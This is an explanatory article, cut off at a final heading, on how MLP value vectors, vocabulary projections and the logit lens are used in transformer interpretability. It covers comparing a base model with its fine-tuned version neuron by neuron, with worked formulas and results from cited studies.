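# Using MLP value vectors and the logit lens to trace how fine-tuning changes what a transformer promotes

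## What do the residual stream, the value vectors and the logit lens refer to?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text. They then usually fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, for example to make it follow instructions or produce less abusive language. Comparing outputs from before and after fine-tuning shows that the behaviour changed, but not which of the network's internal computations changed.

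One way to look for how fine-tuning changes a model internally is to examine its MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, also called feed-forward layers), whose weights include tens of thousands of fixed vectors. Researchers multiply these vectors by the model's output matrix to get ranked lists of tokens, then compare the lists from the base model (before fine-tuning) with those from the fine-tuned model. The method depends on seeing a transformer as one long sum, a view that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out in detail.

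### From a token to a prediction

Take the last token of a prompt. The model first looks up a vector for it, the token's embedding. In the 12-layer version of GPT-2, an openly available model from 2019 that much of this research uses, the vector has 768 entries. Each layer then makes two additions to it. The attention part gathers information from this position and from earlier ones in the text, and adds the result. The MLP part takes the updated vector at this one position, computes an output from it, and adds that too. After L layers the vector is

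x_L = x_0 + (a_1 + f_1) + (a_2 + f_2) + … + (a_L + f_L)

where x_0 is the embedding, a_l the output of the attention part of layer l, and f_l the output of its MLP part. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer passes to a later one has to travel through it. No layer overwrites the stream, although a layer can cancel an earlier addition by adding its negative, and they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this.

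To obtain a prediction, the model normalises x_L (the details matter and come below) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row u_w for each token w in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 such rows. The dot product of row and stream is the token's score, or logit, s_w. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_w = exp(s_w) / Σ exp(s)

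Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities where they were, so a logit means something only in comparison with other logits.

### The MLP output as a weighted sum

An MLP layer consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in the 12-layer GPT-2. Neuron i has a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i, both as wide as the residual stream. The layer takes the dot product of the key with its input x, which is the stream after a normalisation, and passes the result through a non-linear function σ. This gives the neuron's coefficient, also known as its activation:

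m_i = σ(k_i · x)

The output of the layer is the sum of all value vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient:

MLP(x) = Σ_i m_i v_i

The term "value vector" comes from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, who call the product m_i v_i a sub-update; "contribution" is the plainer word for it. The division of labour is strict. The value vector is a parameter, the same for every text the model will ever process, and the input affects only the number in front of it. Over its 12 layers the small GPT-2 adds 36,864 such contributions to the stream at each position, most of them with low weight. (Attention heads have keys and values as well, but those are different objects: a head computes them afresh for every token.)

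More recent models use a gated MLP. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, give the form found in Llama, Gemma and Mistral, three families of open models. Each neuron has a second input vector, the gate vector g_i, and its coefficient is a product of two factors:

m_i = σ(g_i · x) × (k_i · x)

When the first factor is near zero, the gate is closed and the neuron adds almost nothing. The formula for the coefficient m_i is more complicated than before, but it still gives one number per neuron and contains all the non-linearity. The layer still multiplies that number by a fixed v_i and sums over neurons, so an analysis written for GPT-2's value vectors also applies to a gated model without any change to the sum.

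The sign of a coefficient has a different meaning in a gated layer. GPT-2's activation function never falls below about −0.17, so a value vector in GPT-2 mostly acts either in its own direction or hardly at all. In a gated layer, the factor k_i · x can have either sign and any size. Yang and colleagues count negative coefficients in about half the neurons of their three gated models and in 87% of those in GPT-2 Medium, the 24-layer version. They attribute both figures to activation functions with a small negative tail, but k_i · x seems a more likely reason for the even split in the gated models. The formula also implies that reversing both k_i and v_i leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of a value vector in Llama is therefore arbitrary, and the tokens at the bottom of its ranked list deserve as much attention as those at the top.

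*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason for treating the single neuron as the unit of analysis: σ acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the layer's hidden units among themselves would change what the layer computes. This makes individual neurons more likely to mean something on their own. The residual stream has no such preferred axes. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating it together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behaviour the same. A single entry of a value vector, such as entry 212, is therefore no more informative than any mixture of entries. Interpreting the vector requires an outside frame of reference, which the unembedding matrix supplies.

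### Scores by layer and by neuron

Multiplication by a matrix is linear: the product with a sum equals the sum of the products. Leave the final normalisation aside for a moment. The logit of token w is then u_w · x_L, and since x_L is a sum, so is the logit. Each attention layer has its share, each MLP layer has its share, and within an MLP layer each neuron has a share of

m_i (u_w · v_i)

Ferrando and colleagues call this quantity direct logit attribution. Geva and colleagues separate its two factors. The dot product u_w · v_i is static, meaning that one can compute it from the weights without running the model on any text. Computing it for every token and sorting the results gives the value vector's vocabulary projection, the ranked list used to compare models. One vector in GPT-2 has "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top of its list. The coefficient m_i is dynamic, meaning that it changes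 with the input, but it is the same for all tokens on a given input. It scales the whole list, and a negative coefficient reverses its order.

Suppose a neuron's coefficient is 2 and the dot product of its value vector with the row for "tea" is 0.5. The neuron adds 1 to the logit of "tea", which multiplies the odds of "tea" against a token with a dot product of zero by e (about 2.7). Geva and colleagues state that a positive score raises a token's probability and a negative one lowers it, which is a good rule of thumb but not strictly true, because softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits. If the same neuron added 3 to the logit of "coffee", and "coffee" was already a strong candidate, "tea" could lose probability despite its positive score. Attributing the difference between two logits, which Ferrando and colleagues also describe, avoids this problem.

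The final normalisation complicates this picture. In GPT-2 it is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Llama 2 uses a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Most of these steps are linear, and one can absorb them into the unembedding matrix in advance, an operation known as folding. Multiply each row u_w entry by entry with the gain, subtract the row's own mean in the case of LayerNorm, and call the result û_w. The logit becomes

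s_w = (û_w · x_L) / r(x_L) + b_w

where b_w is a constant for each token that comes from the learned bias, and r(x_L) is the divisor. Folding matters for the ranked lists. The gain stretches some entries of the stream more than others, so a projection that leaves it out can put the tokens in a different order from the one the model's own output stage would give. Geva and colleagues omit the normalisation in their main analysis and report, from a separate check, that their findings hold with it included.

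The divisor will not fold, since it depends on the whole stream and so on the input. For a single value vector this does no harm to the list, because dividing every score by the same number keeps the order. Magnitudes are another matter. If the rest of the stream doubles in size, a given contribution counts for half as much at the output, although neither the coefficient nor the value vector has moved. Between a base model and its fine-tuned version the same m_i v_i can therefore have different weight. The usual remedy is to take r(x_L) from the actual run and treat it as a constant, which makes the split exact:

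s_w = b_w + (1/r) × (û_w · x_0 + Σ_l û_w · a_l + Σ_l Σ_i m_i (û_w · v_i))

The inner sum runs over the neurons of layer l. In models whose MLP layers have an output bias, such as GPT-2, each layer adds one more fixed term. The decomposition is exact, but it does not show what would happen if a neuron were removed, because removing its contribution would change r and shift every other term slightly.

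### The logit lens

The unembedding matrix can also be applied to the whole residual stream, at any layer. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens, which takes the residual stream of an intermediate layer, x_l, and passes it through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix as though it were the last. This yields a full ranking of the vocabulary at each layer. Ferrando and colleagues note that this ranking can be regarded as the prediction the model would make if it skipped all its later layers. Apart from the normalisation, the logits at layer l are a partial sum of the final logits, containing only the contributions made up to and including that layer.

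Northeastern's *Week 1*, the opening notes of a university course on interpretability, illustrates the logit lens with the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". The top token changes through the layers from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" and finally to "trumpet". It is easy to read too much into such a sequence. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, caution that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top tokens. The lens hardly works in some models, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports implausible readings for BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

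The lens and the vocabulary projection use the same matrix but give different kinds of information. A projection of v_i describes a weight and is the same for every prompt, while a lens reading describes the model's state during one run on one text. Lens readings can be informative when comparing two versions of a model, even when both give fluent answers. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, prompted GPT-2 XL with "Elon Musk was born in" and found that tokens related to South Africa entered the lens's top ten at layer 39. They then altered the weights of one MLP layer, using the editing method ROME, so that the model answered "Germany". In the edited model, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. They conclude that the edit did not simply replace one stored fact with another. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on a single prompt and on a targeted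 edit rather than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version

Fine-tuning may adjust all of a model's weights or only a few. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to train fewer weights, freezes an original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. If the adapter is on the MLP output matrix, the change to each value vector in that layer must lie in the small subspace spanned by the columns of B. If only the attention matrices have adapters, the value vectors don't change.

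Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, is the standard measure of how far a vector has turned. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, and it ignores length. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on residual-stream vectors to detect some property of the text, such as whether it is toxic. The probe's weights form a direction in the stream, which researchers can compare with value vectors using cosine similarity. High probe accuracy shows that the property is present in the stream, but not that the model uses it.

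Researchers can test whether a model uses information in its activations with activation patching. They run the model on one input, replace chosen activations with those from another run, and measure how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" as an example. If copying the residual stream vector at one layer and position from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that vector was enough to cause the change. Researchers can also patch activations between models. Yang and colleagues give selected neurons in a base model the average coefficients they have after fine-tuning, then measure how much of the behavioural change appears.

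Patching normally captures a neuron's total effect, which has two parts. The direct effect goes straight from the neuron's output to the logits, and the formula m_i (û_w · v_i) / r measures it. The indirect effect goes through later layers, which take the altered stream as input and produce different outputs, including at later positions in the text through attention. A neuron in the last MLP layer has no indirect effect on the token it helps to predict. For a neuron in an early layer, the indirect effect may be most of the total, and the neuron's ranked list of tokens does not show it.

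Fine-tuning can change a model's output in several ways. It may change the value vectors, so that the same neurons add something different to the stream. It may leave the vectors in place but change their coefficients, either because the key and gate vectors moved or because earlier layers now deliver a different input. Or a neuron may make the same contribution as before while later layers, or the output stage, process the stream differently. A ranked list computed from v_i can show only the first of these changes. Yang and colleagues studied direct preference optimization (DPO), a fine-tuning method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, and found a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the MLP value vectors before and after it. Yet on prompts chosen to provoke abuse, GPT-2 Medium's average toxicity score fell from 0.545 to 0.210. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about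 eight degrees, and small turns in many thousands of vectors could add up, so the similarity alone does not show whether the drop came from the vectors, their coefficients or the later layers.

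## What do a value vector's top tokens tell us?

The GPT-2 value vector with "coffee", "tea" and "soda" among its top tokens suggests that the model becomes more likely to name a drink when the vector's neuron is active, which is often roughly right. This reading can be wrong because a token's probability also depends on the other tokens' logits, because the neuron's coefficient can be negative, or because the neuron has more than one theme.

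### From scores to probabilities

To isolate the effect of one neuron, Geva and colleagues add its contribution m_i v_i to the residual stream x of some layer, then apply the unembedding matrix and the softmax, without the normalisation, as though that layer were the last. The probability of token w becomes

p'_w = exp(u_w · x + m_i (u_w · v_i)) / Z'

where Z', the normaliser, is the sum of the numerators over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the numerator splits in two:

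exp(u_w · x) × exp(m_i (u_w · v_i))

The first factor is the token's unnormalised probability before the neuron's contribution, and the second is the amount by which the neuron multiplies it. The exponent in the second factor is the token's score, δ_w, which is the static dot product from the ranked list times the input-dependent coefficient. Doubling the coefficient squares the second factor for every token.

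The rule that a positive score raises a token's probability depends on one further step, in which Geva and colleagues treat the normaliser as constant. The normaliser is the same for every token, so it cannot change their order, but it does change when the contribution is added. This mistake is common. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) look for value vectors that promote abusive words in GPT-2 Medium, and they state the same rule in their preliminaries. *Sharing Matters* (2024), a study of neurons across languages and tasks, repeats the derivation, including the word "constant".

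Dividing the new probability by the old one gives the correct condition:

p'_w / p_w = exp(δ_w) / Σ_t p_t exp(δ_t)

The denominator is the average of exp(δ) over all tokens, each weighted by its probability before the contribution. A token gains only if its own factor exceeds that average. Take a vocabulary of three equally likely tokens, to which a neuron gives scores of 1, 3 and 0:

| Token | Score | Factor | Probability before | Probability after |
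|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.72 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| B | 3 | 20.09 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

The average factor is 7.93, which corresponds to a score of about 2.07. Token A has a positive score but still loses two thirds of its probability.

The ranked list is still mostly useful after this correction. When the coefficient is positive, the ratio p'_w / p_w rises with a token's score, so the list ranks tokens by their relative gain in probability. The top token then always gains probability and the bottom token always loses it, unless all the scores are equal. The list doesn't show where gains turn into losses, because the break-even score depends on the probabilities the model had already assigned, which vary with the prompt.

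Comparing two tokens avoids the difficulty because the normaliser cancels, so the log odds of w against another token f change by exactly δ_w − δ_f. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) scores value vectors this way on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical continuations, and finds a small number of neurons that consistently favour the grammatical one. One GPT-2 neuron favours singular nouns over plural ones after "this" or "that", such as "movie" over "movies" after "William described this". Another does the reverse after "these" or "those". The comparison requires choosing a rival token in advance, which is easy when testing grammar, but it is less helpful for finding what theme, if any, a vector promotes.

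### Finding themes in the lists

Geva and colleagues had graduate students in language processing look for patterns in the top tokens of value vectors. The vectors came from the 12-layer GPT-2 and from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words. The researchers drew 10 vectors at random from each layer, for a total of 120 from GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM, and gave the students the 30 top-scoring tokens for each vector. The students described each pattern that at least four tokens shared and classed it as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs). For WikiLM they had a third class, names. They spent an average of 8.5 minutes on each vector.

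People find patterns in noise, so the students also annotated lists from random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones. In GPT-2, they matched 36.7% of the top tokens of real vectors to a concept, against 16% for random vectors. In WikiLM, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. For GPT-2, this means that on average about 11 of the 30 tokens in a real vector's list seemed to fit a concept, compared with about five in a random vector's list.

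The breakdown by type is stronger evidence than the totals. In WikiLM, the students found no semantic or syntactic concepts in the random lists, so the whole 22.7% came from names, which make up a large part of that vocabulary. In GPT-2, they marked 24.9% of the real vectors' tokens as semantic, compared with 4% of those in the random lists. They also found themes in every layer, matching 20% to 65% of tokens per layer in GPT-2 and 40% to 70% in WikiLM. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had tied value vectors to predictions mainly in the upper layers.

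Geva and colleagues regard their totals as underestimates, because the students saw tokens without context and some patterns need specialist knowledge. In their one fully annotated example, a WikiLM vector, the student assigned 24 of the 30 words to positions and directions, such as "front", "rear", "aft", "upstream" and "north". The student left out "hind", probably because the dictionary gloss beside it described a spotted fish. This omission supports their view, but the student was also lax, recording a second concept, naming, from only three words when the instructions required four. Both kinds of error affect real and random lists alike, so the difference between their totals is more trustworthy than either total.

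The study also asked whether one needs to go down to single neurons. The students annotated lists for the summed output of entire MLP layers, and the answer depends on what counts as a concept:

| Top tokens that fit a concept | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vectors, without stopwords | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Single value vectors, with stopwords | 37% | 55.1% |
| Whole-layer outputs, without stopwords | 11.8% | 19.7% |
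| Whole-layer outputs, with stopwords | 46% | 39.4% |

Stopwords here are very common words, such as "the" and "of", and punctuation. GPT-2's layer outputs look more coherent than its single vectors when stopwords are counted, but less coherent than random vectors when they are excluded. For GPT-2, the claim that decomposition makes the MLP more readable therefore depends on excluding stopwords. This is sensible for someone interested in content, because we learn little about a text's topic from a layer output that promotes "the" and a comma, but it doesn't mean that the layer output is noise.

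Projecting a value vector directly onto the vocabulary omits LayerNorm. To check whether this matters, Geva and colleagues compared the top 30 tokens for each GPT-2 value vector with and without LayerNorm applied before projection. The overlap, measured as shared tokens divided by all distinct tokens in the two lists, averaged 64.5%, or about 23 or 24 of the 30 tokens. For random vectors it was close to zero. They conclude that the same concepts appear either way. This is plausible when a dozen tokens share a theme, but six or seven changed entries could matter when only four do. The check is also approximate, because the model normalises the whole residual stream, never one value vector alone. Folding the learned gain into the unembedding matrix therefore gives a closer match to the model's output step.

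### Do the lists predict what the model does?

Even if people can recognise a theme in a value vector's top tokens, that theme may not affect what the model writes. Geva and colleagues therefore followed individual predictions through the layers of two models, WikiLM and the 24-layer GPT-2, on 2,000 Wikipedia passages. At each layer they examined the 10 largest contributions, measured by the absolute coefficient times the length of the value vector. Ten neurons are 0.24% of a layer, but they typically accounted for around 5% of the combined size of all contributions, and for more than 10% in some layers.

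They compared two kinds of event. In a saturation event, an MLP layer moves the model's eventual answer into first place, where it stays through the remaining layers. In an elimination event, the layer moves the top-ranked token out of first place. The table gives the scores that the promoted or eliminated token received from the 10 largest contributions, averaged over all events.

| Model and event | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
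|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM, saturation | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM, elimination | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

Ten randomly chosen contributions from the same GPT-2 layers gave scores of only about ±0.2. Winning tokens get a strong push from a few neurons, whereas losing tokens get almost nothing on average. Geva and colleagues infer that MLP layers work by promotion, and that a favourite loses its place because other tokens overtake it. The contrast between 8.5 and 4.0 supports the claim about winning tokens. The claim about losing tokens is weaker, because it treats zero as neutral, and softmax has no neutral score. If the large contributions gave most rival tokens a score of 2, a token with a mean of 0.1 would lose ground just as if those contributions had pushed it down. Measuring each score against the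 probability-weighted average would settle the question.

The pattern does not hold near the output. In GPT-2's last two layers, some of the largest contributions give the leading token strongly negative scores. Geva and colleagues trace the extreme scores to 1.7% of GPT-2's value vectors. Some of these vectors, spread over all layers, promote very common words, while others, in the upper layers, have rare and unlikely tokens at the top of their lists. The upper-layer neurons are mostly active on very short inputs or when the next token is easy to guess, and Geva and colleagues suggest that they carry the prediction forward without changing the leading tokens. If so, the list for such a neuron ranks tokens accurately but is a poor guide to its function, because the neuron does not steer the model towards the rare words at the top.

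Changing the coefficients by hand is a more direct test. Geva and colleagues read the lists of top tokens and, in under five minutes, picked 10 value vectors in the 24-layer GPT-2 with words such as "safe", "thank" and "peaceful" near the top. They then fixed their coefficients at 3, a high value, while the model completed 1,225 prompts known to draw out abusive text. They used an automated classifier, the Perspective API, to evaluate the completions.

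| Method | Toxic completions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| 10 vectors chosen by reading the lists | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| 10 vectors chosen by automatic grading | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-Debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Banning a list of words | 46.9% | not reported |

Toxicity fell by 47%, more than with either of the other methods. (Self-Debiasing lowers the probability of words that become more likely when the prompt includes an open request for abuse.) But perplexity, shown in the last column, rose by about 17%, the largest increase among the three interventions with a reported figure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

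The automatically graded vectors serve as a rough control. Geva and colleagues drew them at random from all vectors whose top tokens the classifier found inoffensive, and raising them cut toxicity by only 10%. So the 47% reduction did not come merely from disturbing the model with 10 large coefficients, and the vectors' top tokens did predict something about their effect. But an unknown part of that reduction is indirect, because the chosen neurons sit in the middle and upper layers, and raising them also changed the input to every later layer.

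The same work also uses value vectors in a rule for stopping the computation early. The rule groups the vectors by cosine similarity and halts when the largest contributions come from groups that usually accompany a settled prediction. In WikiLM, it skipped 20% of the layers and gave the model's final answer in 94.1% of cases. This is weaker evidence about the top-token lists, because the rule never uses the tokens and classifiers trained on the residual stream did about as well.

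### Neurons that mix concepts

Geva and colleagues found 1.1 concepts per vector in GPT-2 and 1.5 in WikiLM, but they could count only concepts visible in a vector's top 30 tokens, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to or promote several unrelated things. The top tokens may then show the strongest theme, or a mix with no recognisable theme. Conversely, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge, several value vectors may together express something that none of them expresses alone.

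Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate the themes within one neuron using only the weights. They start with a statistic called kurtosis. To calculate it, they subtract the mean from the logits z that a vector assigns to the vocabulary, divide by the standard deviation, raise the results to the fourth power, average them and subtract 3. A bell curve has a kurtosis of zero. A vector with very large logits for a few tokens and almost none for the rest has high kurtosis, as one would expect of a neuron with a single theme. They checked this on neurons that earlier researchers had identified as encoding one concept. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and higher than 95% in OLMo-7B.

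Their method, ROTATE, searches for directions v that are close to the neuron's weight vector w and have high kurtosis. It minimises

−λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + (1 − cos(v, w))

where z now holds the logits of v, cos is the cosine similarity, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. To produce v, the method reflects w in a plane and adjusts the plane by gradient descent. One reflection can turn a vector into any other of the same length, so the search is free to go in any direction despite using so simple an operation. The resulting v is a "vocabulary channel". ROTATE then masks the tokens with extreme logits, so that the next search has to find something else, and repeats the process 50 times. Without the mask the searches keep returning to much the same tokens. With it, four runs from different random starting points found largely the same channels, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.9 between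 matched pairs.

For example, one neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned model, has a value vector with a channel for riding ("ride", "bike", "motorcycle"), one for parents ("mother", "mom", "father") and one for mechanisms. A positive coefficient promotes the parent words and suppresses the riding and mechanism words.

For 20 gate vectors in the same model, Avrahamy and colleagues checked where each channel's top 50 tokens ranked in the list for the undivided vector. They found 97.1% of them outside the top 200, with a median rank of 122,302 in a vocabulary of 256,000. They take this as evidence that channels reveal tokens that direct projection misses. The result also gives reason for some suspicion, because tokens picked at random would have about the same median rank. In a space of some two thousand dimensions, turning a vector by 20 or 30 degrees is typically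 enough to put almost any chosen token at the top of its list. A channel's closeness to w is therefore weak evidence that it reflects what the neuron does, and the case for ROTATE depends on tests of behaviour.

Avrahamy and colleagues ran these tests on 100 random neurons from each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B-it and two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared the results with those of a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents the residual stream as a combination of many directions, only a few of which are active at once. In the first test, a language model described each channel, then wrote 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others. In the second test, a language model was given a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the matching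 channel's description out of five.

| Test | ROTATE | Sparse autoencoders | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description predicts activation | 46–71% | 33–49% | 17–25% |
| Description matches activating text | 49–60% | 36–49% | 20% |

ROTATE did better in every layer, though in Gemma more than half of its channels failed the first test. Avrahamy and colleagues also divided the ordinary ranked list into successive blocks of 50 tokens and treated each block as a channel. On 20 Gemma neurons, only 10% of these blocks passed the first test, and the second test gave a match in 4% of cases. This suggests that reading further down the same list rarely reveals a neuron's other themes.

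Those tests all concern the gate vector, which helps determine when a neuron is active. The evidence for value vectors comes from a decoding experiment. Avrahamy and colleagues inserted a greatly enlarged value vector into the residual stream, at a point where the prompt led the model to repeat a word, and recorded the words it produced. Removing one channel from the vector made that channel's tokens 87% to 90% rarer, while removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more frequent on average, with a wide spread between cases. The channels are therefore fairly separate in decoding, but the experiment doesn't show whether each has its own effect on ordinary text, where the value vector arrives at its normal size among thousands of others.

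ROTATE produced better neuron descriptions than methods based on the texts that activate a neuron most. When the test texts came from ranks 100 to 500, a language model acting as judge preferred ROTATE's descriptions in 63% to 69% of comparisons with the strongest such method. On the very top texts, ROTATE nearly tied with a method that combined activating texts and ordinary vocabulary projections. Avrahamy and colleagues point out that ROTATE can only find themes that align with the vocabulary. Neither ROTATE nor any ranked list of tokens can describe neurons that track position in the text or adjust how confident the prediction is.

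### When the coefficient is negative

A neuron with a negative coefficient promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list. For example, a coefficient of −2 turns a dot product of −0.5 into a score of +1. The annotators in the 2022 study never saw these bottom tokens. Geva and colleagues noticed negative coefficients among the 10 largest contributions in some GPT-2 layers, but negative coefficients are normal in gated models.

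Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, which Avrahamy and colleagues analyse, promotes different tokens depending on the sign of its coefficient. On a line of C code full of comparison operators, the coefficient was +2.76. When it is positive, the neuron promotes "negative", "positive", dashes and closing brackets. On a sentence beginning "Still, it wasn't until 1817", the coefficient was −4.53. The gate was open because the text contained a time marker, but the key vector pointed away from the input, which made the coefficient negative. In that case the neuron promotes "until", "wasn't", "wait" and equivalents of "until" in other languages.

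Avrahamy and colleagues use skewness to tell which end of a channel carries the theme. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, with deviations measured in standard deviations. The extreme logits lie at the top of the channel if skewness is positive and at the bottom if it is negative. The "until" channel of neuron 9005, for example, has a skewness of −4.2. Calculating skewness requires only the weights, but finding out which end the model uses on a given text requires running the model and recording the sign of the coefficient.

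## How can a base model and its fine-tuned version be compared neuron by neuron?

Researchers run the same text through the base model and its fine-tuned version, then plot the logit lens readings for a few chosen tokens at each layer. They find the layers where the two models' curves separate and look inside those layers for the neurons responsible. This only describes a difference, so the last step is to change those neurons and see whether the behaviour changes too.

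### Matching the neurons

The procedure assumes that neuron 500 of layer 14 is the same neuron in both models. The architecture does not guarantee this, because shuffling the neurons of an MLP layer, while keeping each neuron's key, gate and value vectors together, leaves the layer's output unchanged. Two models could therefore compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, tested this on one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 8,960 neurons per layer. The MLP weights of the base and instruction-tuned versions had a cosine similarity of about 1.000. Randomly shuffling the base model's neurons reduced the similarity to 0.002, although the layer's outputs changed only by rounding error. This shows that the layer's neurons were in the same order in both versions. Average similarities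 above 0.99 in eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models suggest that this is normal.

Longer training weakens the match. The Coder and Math versions of Qwen2.5 come from further pre-training on specialised text, and Wang finds average similarities of only 0.53 to 0.75 between them and their base models. That is still far above 0.002, so many neurons may have kept their positions. But the average gives the short lists of normalisation gains the same weight as the large MLP matrices, and the gains probably stay similar even when the neurons change. Computing the cosine for each neuron separately is safer, even for lightly tuned models, because a single figure for the whole matrix hides large changes in individual neurons. If one of 8,960 equally long value vectors turned through 90 degrees and the rest did not change, the cosine for the whole matrix would drop by about 0.0001.

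### Choosing the text

A fine-tuned model may process most text much as its base model does. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. Their activations were similar at every depth on web text, but diverged in the later layers on instruction prompts. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models fine-tuned on a word-guessing game. Fine-tuning shifted their activations roughly three to five times as much on prompts from the game as on neutral prompts. Comparing models only on neutral text could therefore miss most of what training changed, and comparing them only on in-domain text can't show whether the change is specific to that domain.

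Chat models use special markers around the user's message (a chat template), which base models usually lack. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), which examines why models agree with a user's stated opinion, gave the base version of Llama-3.1-8B plain sentences to complete and gave the instruction-tuned version the same wording inside its chat template. Any difference between the models could therefore come from the template, but not from the wording. For a neuron-by-neuron subtraction, both models should also process exactly the same tokens at least once, even if the format is unusual for one of them.

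### From lens curves to neurons

Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to turn down certain requests, so that it begins its answer with "Sorry" where the base model begins with "Sure". The natural quantity to plot is the difference between the lens's logits for these two tokens. Leaving out a constant, it is

D_l = (û_Sorry − û_Sure) · x_l / r(x_l)

Researchers compute D_l at each layer for both models. If the curves match up to layer 18 and separate between layers 18 and 22, the preference for "Sorry" becomes visible in those four layers. It may have started earlier, because a layer can alter the stream in directions that barely affect these two logits, and a later layer can turn that alteration into a preference. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* also found that the logit lens systematically favours some vocabulary items. Subtracting one model's D_l from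 the other's cancels this bias only if it is the same in both models.

The logit lens divides by r(x_l), which changes from layer to layer, so a curve can move even where no layer has added anything in favour of either token. To attribute the change to layers, one can instead divide at every layer by r(x_L), the divisor from the end of the same run. Each step in the curve then equals what that layer's attention and MLP added to the difference in logits.

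The MLP part is a sum over neurons, so the analysis can continue down to single neurons. Let e be the folded unembedding row for the chosen token, or the difference between two rows, and let s = e · v be the dot product with a neuron's value vector. Setting the divisor aside, the neuron adds ms to the score, where m is its coefficient. If Δ stands for the fine-tuned model's value minus the base model's, and m and s are the base model's values, the change is exactly

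Δ(ms) = Δm·s + m·Δs + Δm·Δs

For example, let the coefficient fall from 3.0 to 0.5 while s slips from 0.80 to 0.79:

| Source of the change | Calculation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | −2.5 × 0.80 | −2.000 |
| Value vector | 3.0 × −0.01 | −0.030 |
| Both together | −2.5 × −0.01 | +0.025 |
| Total | 0.5 × 0.79 − 3.0 × 0.80 | −2.005 |

The neuron has lost most of its effect on this token, although s, the part that a ranked list shows, has hardly changed. The vector term isn't always this small. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) found that fine-tuning did change the value vectors in a robot-control model, mainly in how they ranked the tokens that stand for actions.

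The third term is a joint effect of both changes. It is positive here because the weaker vector matters less once the coefficient has fallen. At a coefficient of 0.5, the change in s subtracts 0.005 instead of 0.03. Splitting the joint term evenly gives −1.9875 for the coefficient and −0.0175 for the vector. When both have changed a lot, it is more honest to report the joint term separately, since any split is a convention.

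Since r usually differs between the models, each model's ms should be divided by its own r before subtracting. The differences, summed over all neurons, equal the change in the MLP layer's direct effect, apart from any output bias. Positive and negative changes cancel in that sum, so ten neurons can account for 80% of the change while hundreds of others also change but happen to balance. The total of the absolute changes is therefore worth reporting too.

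### New computation or new input?

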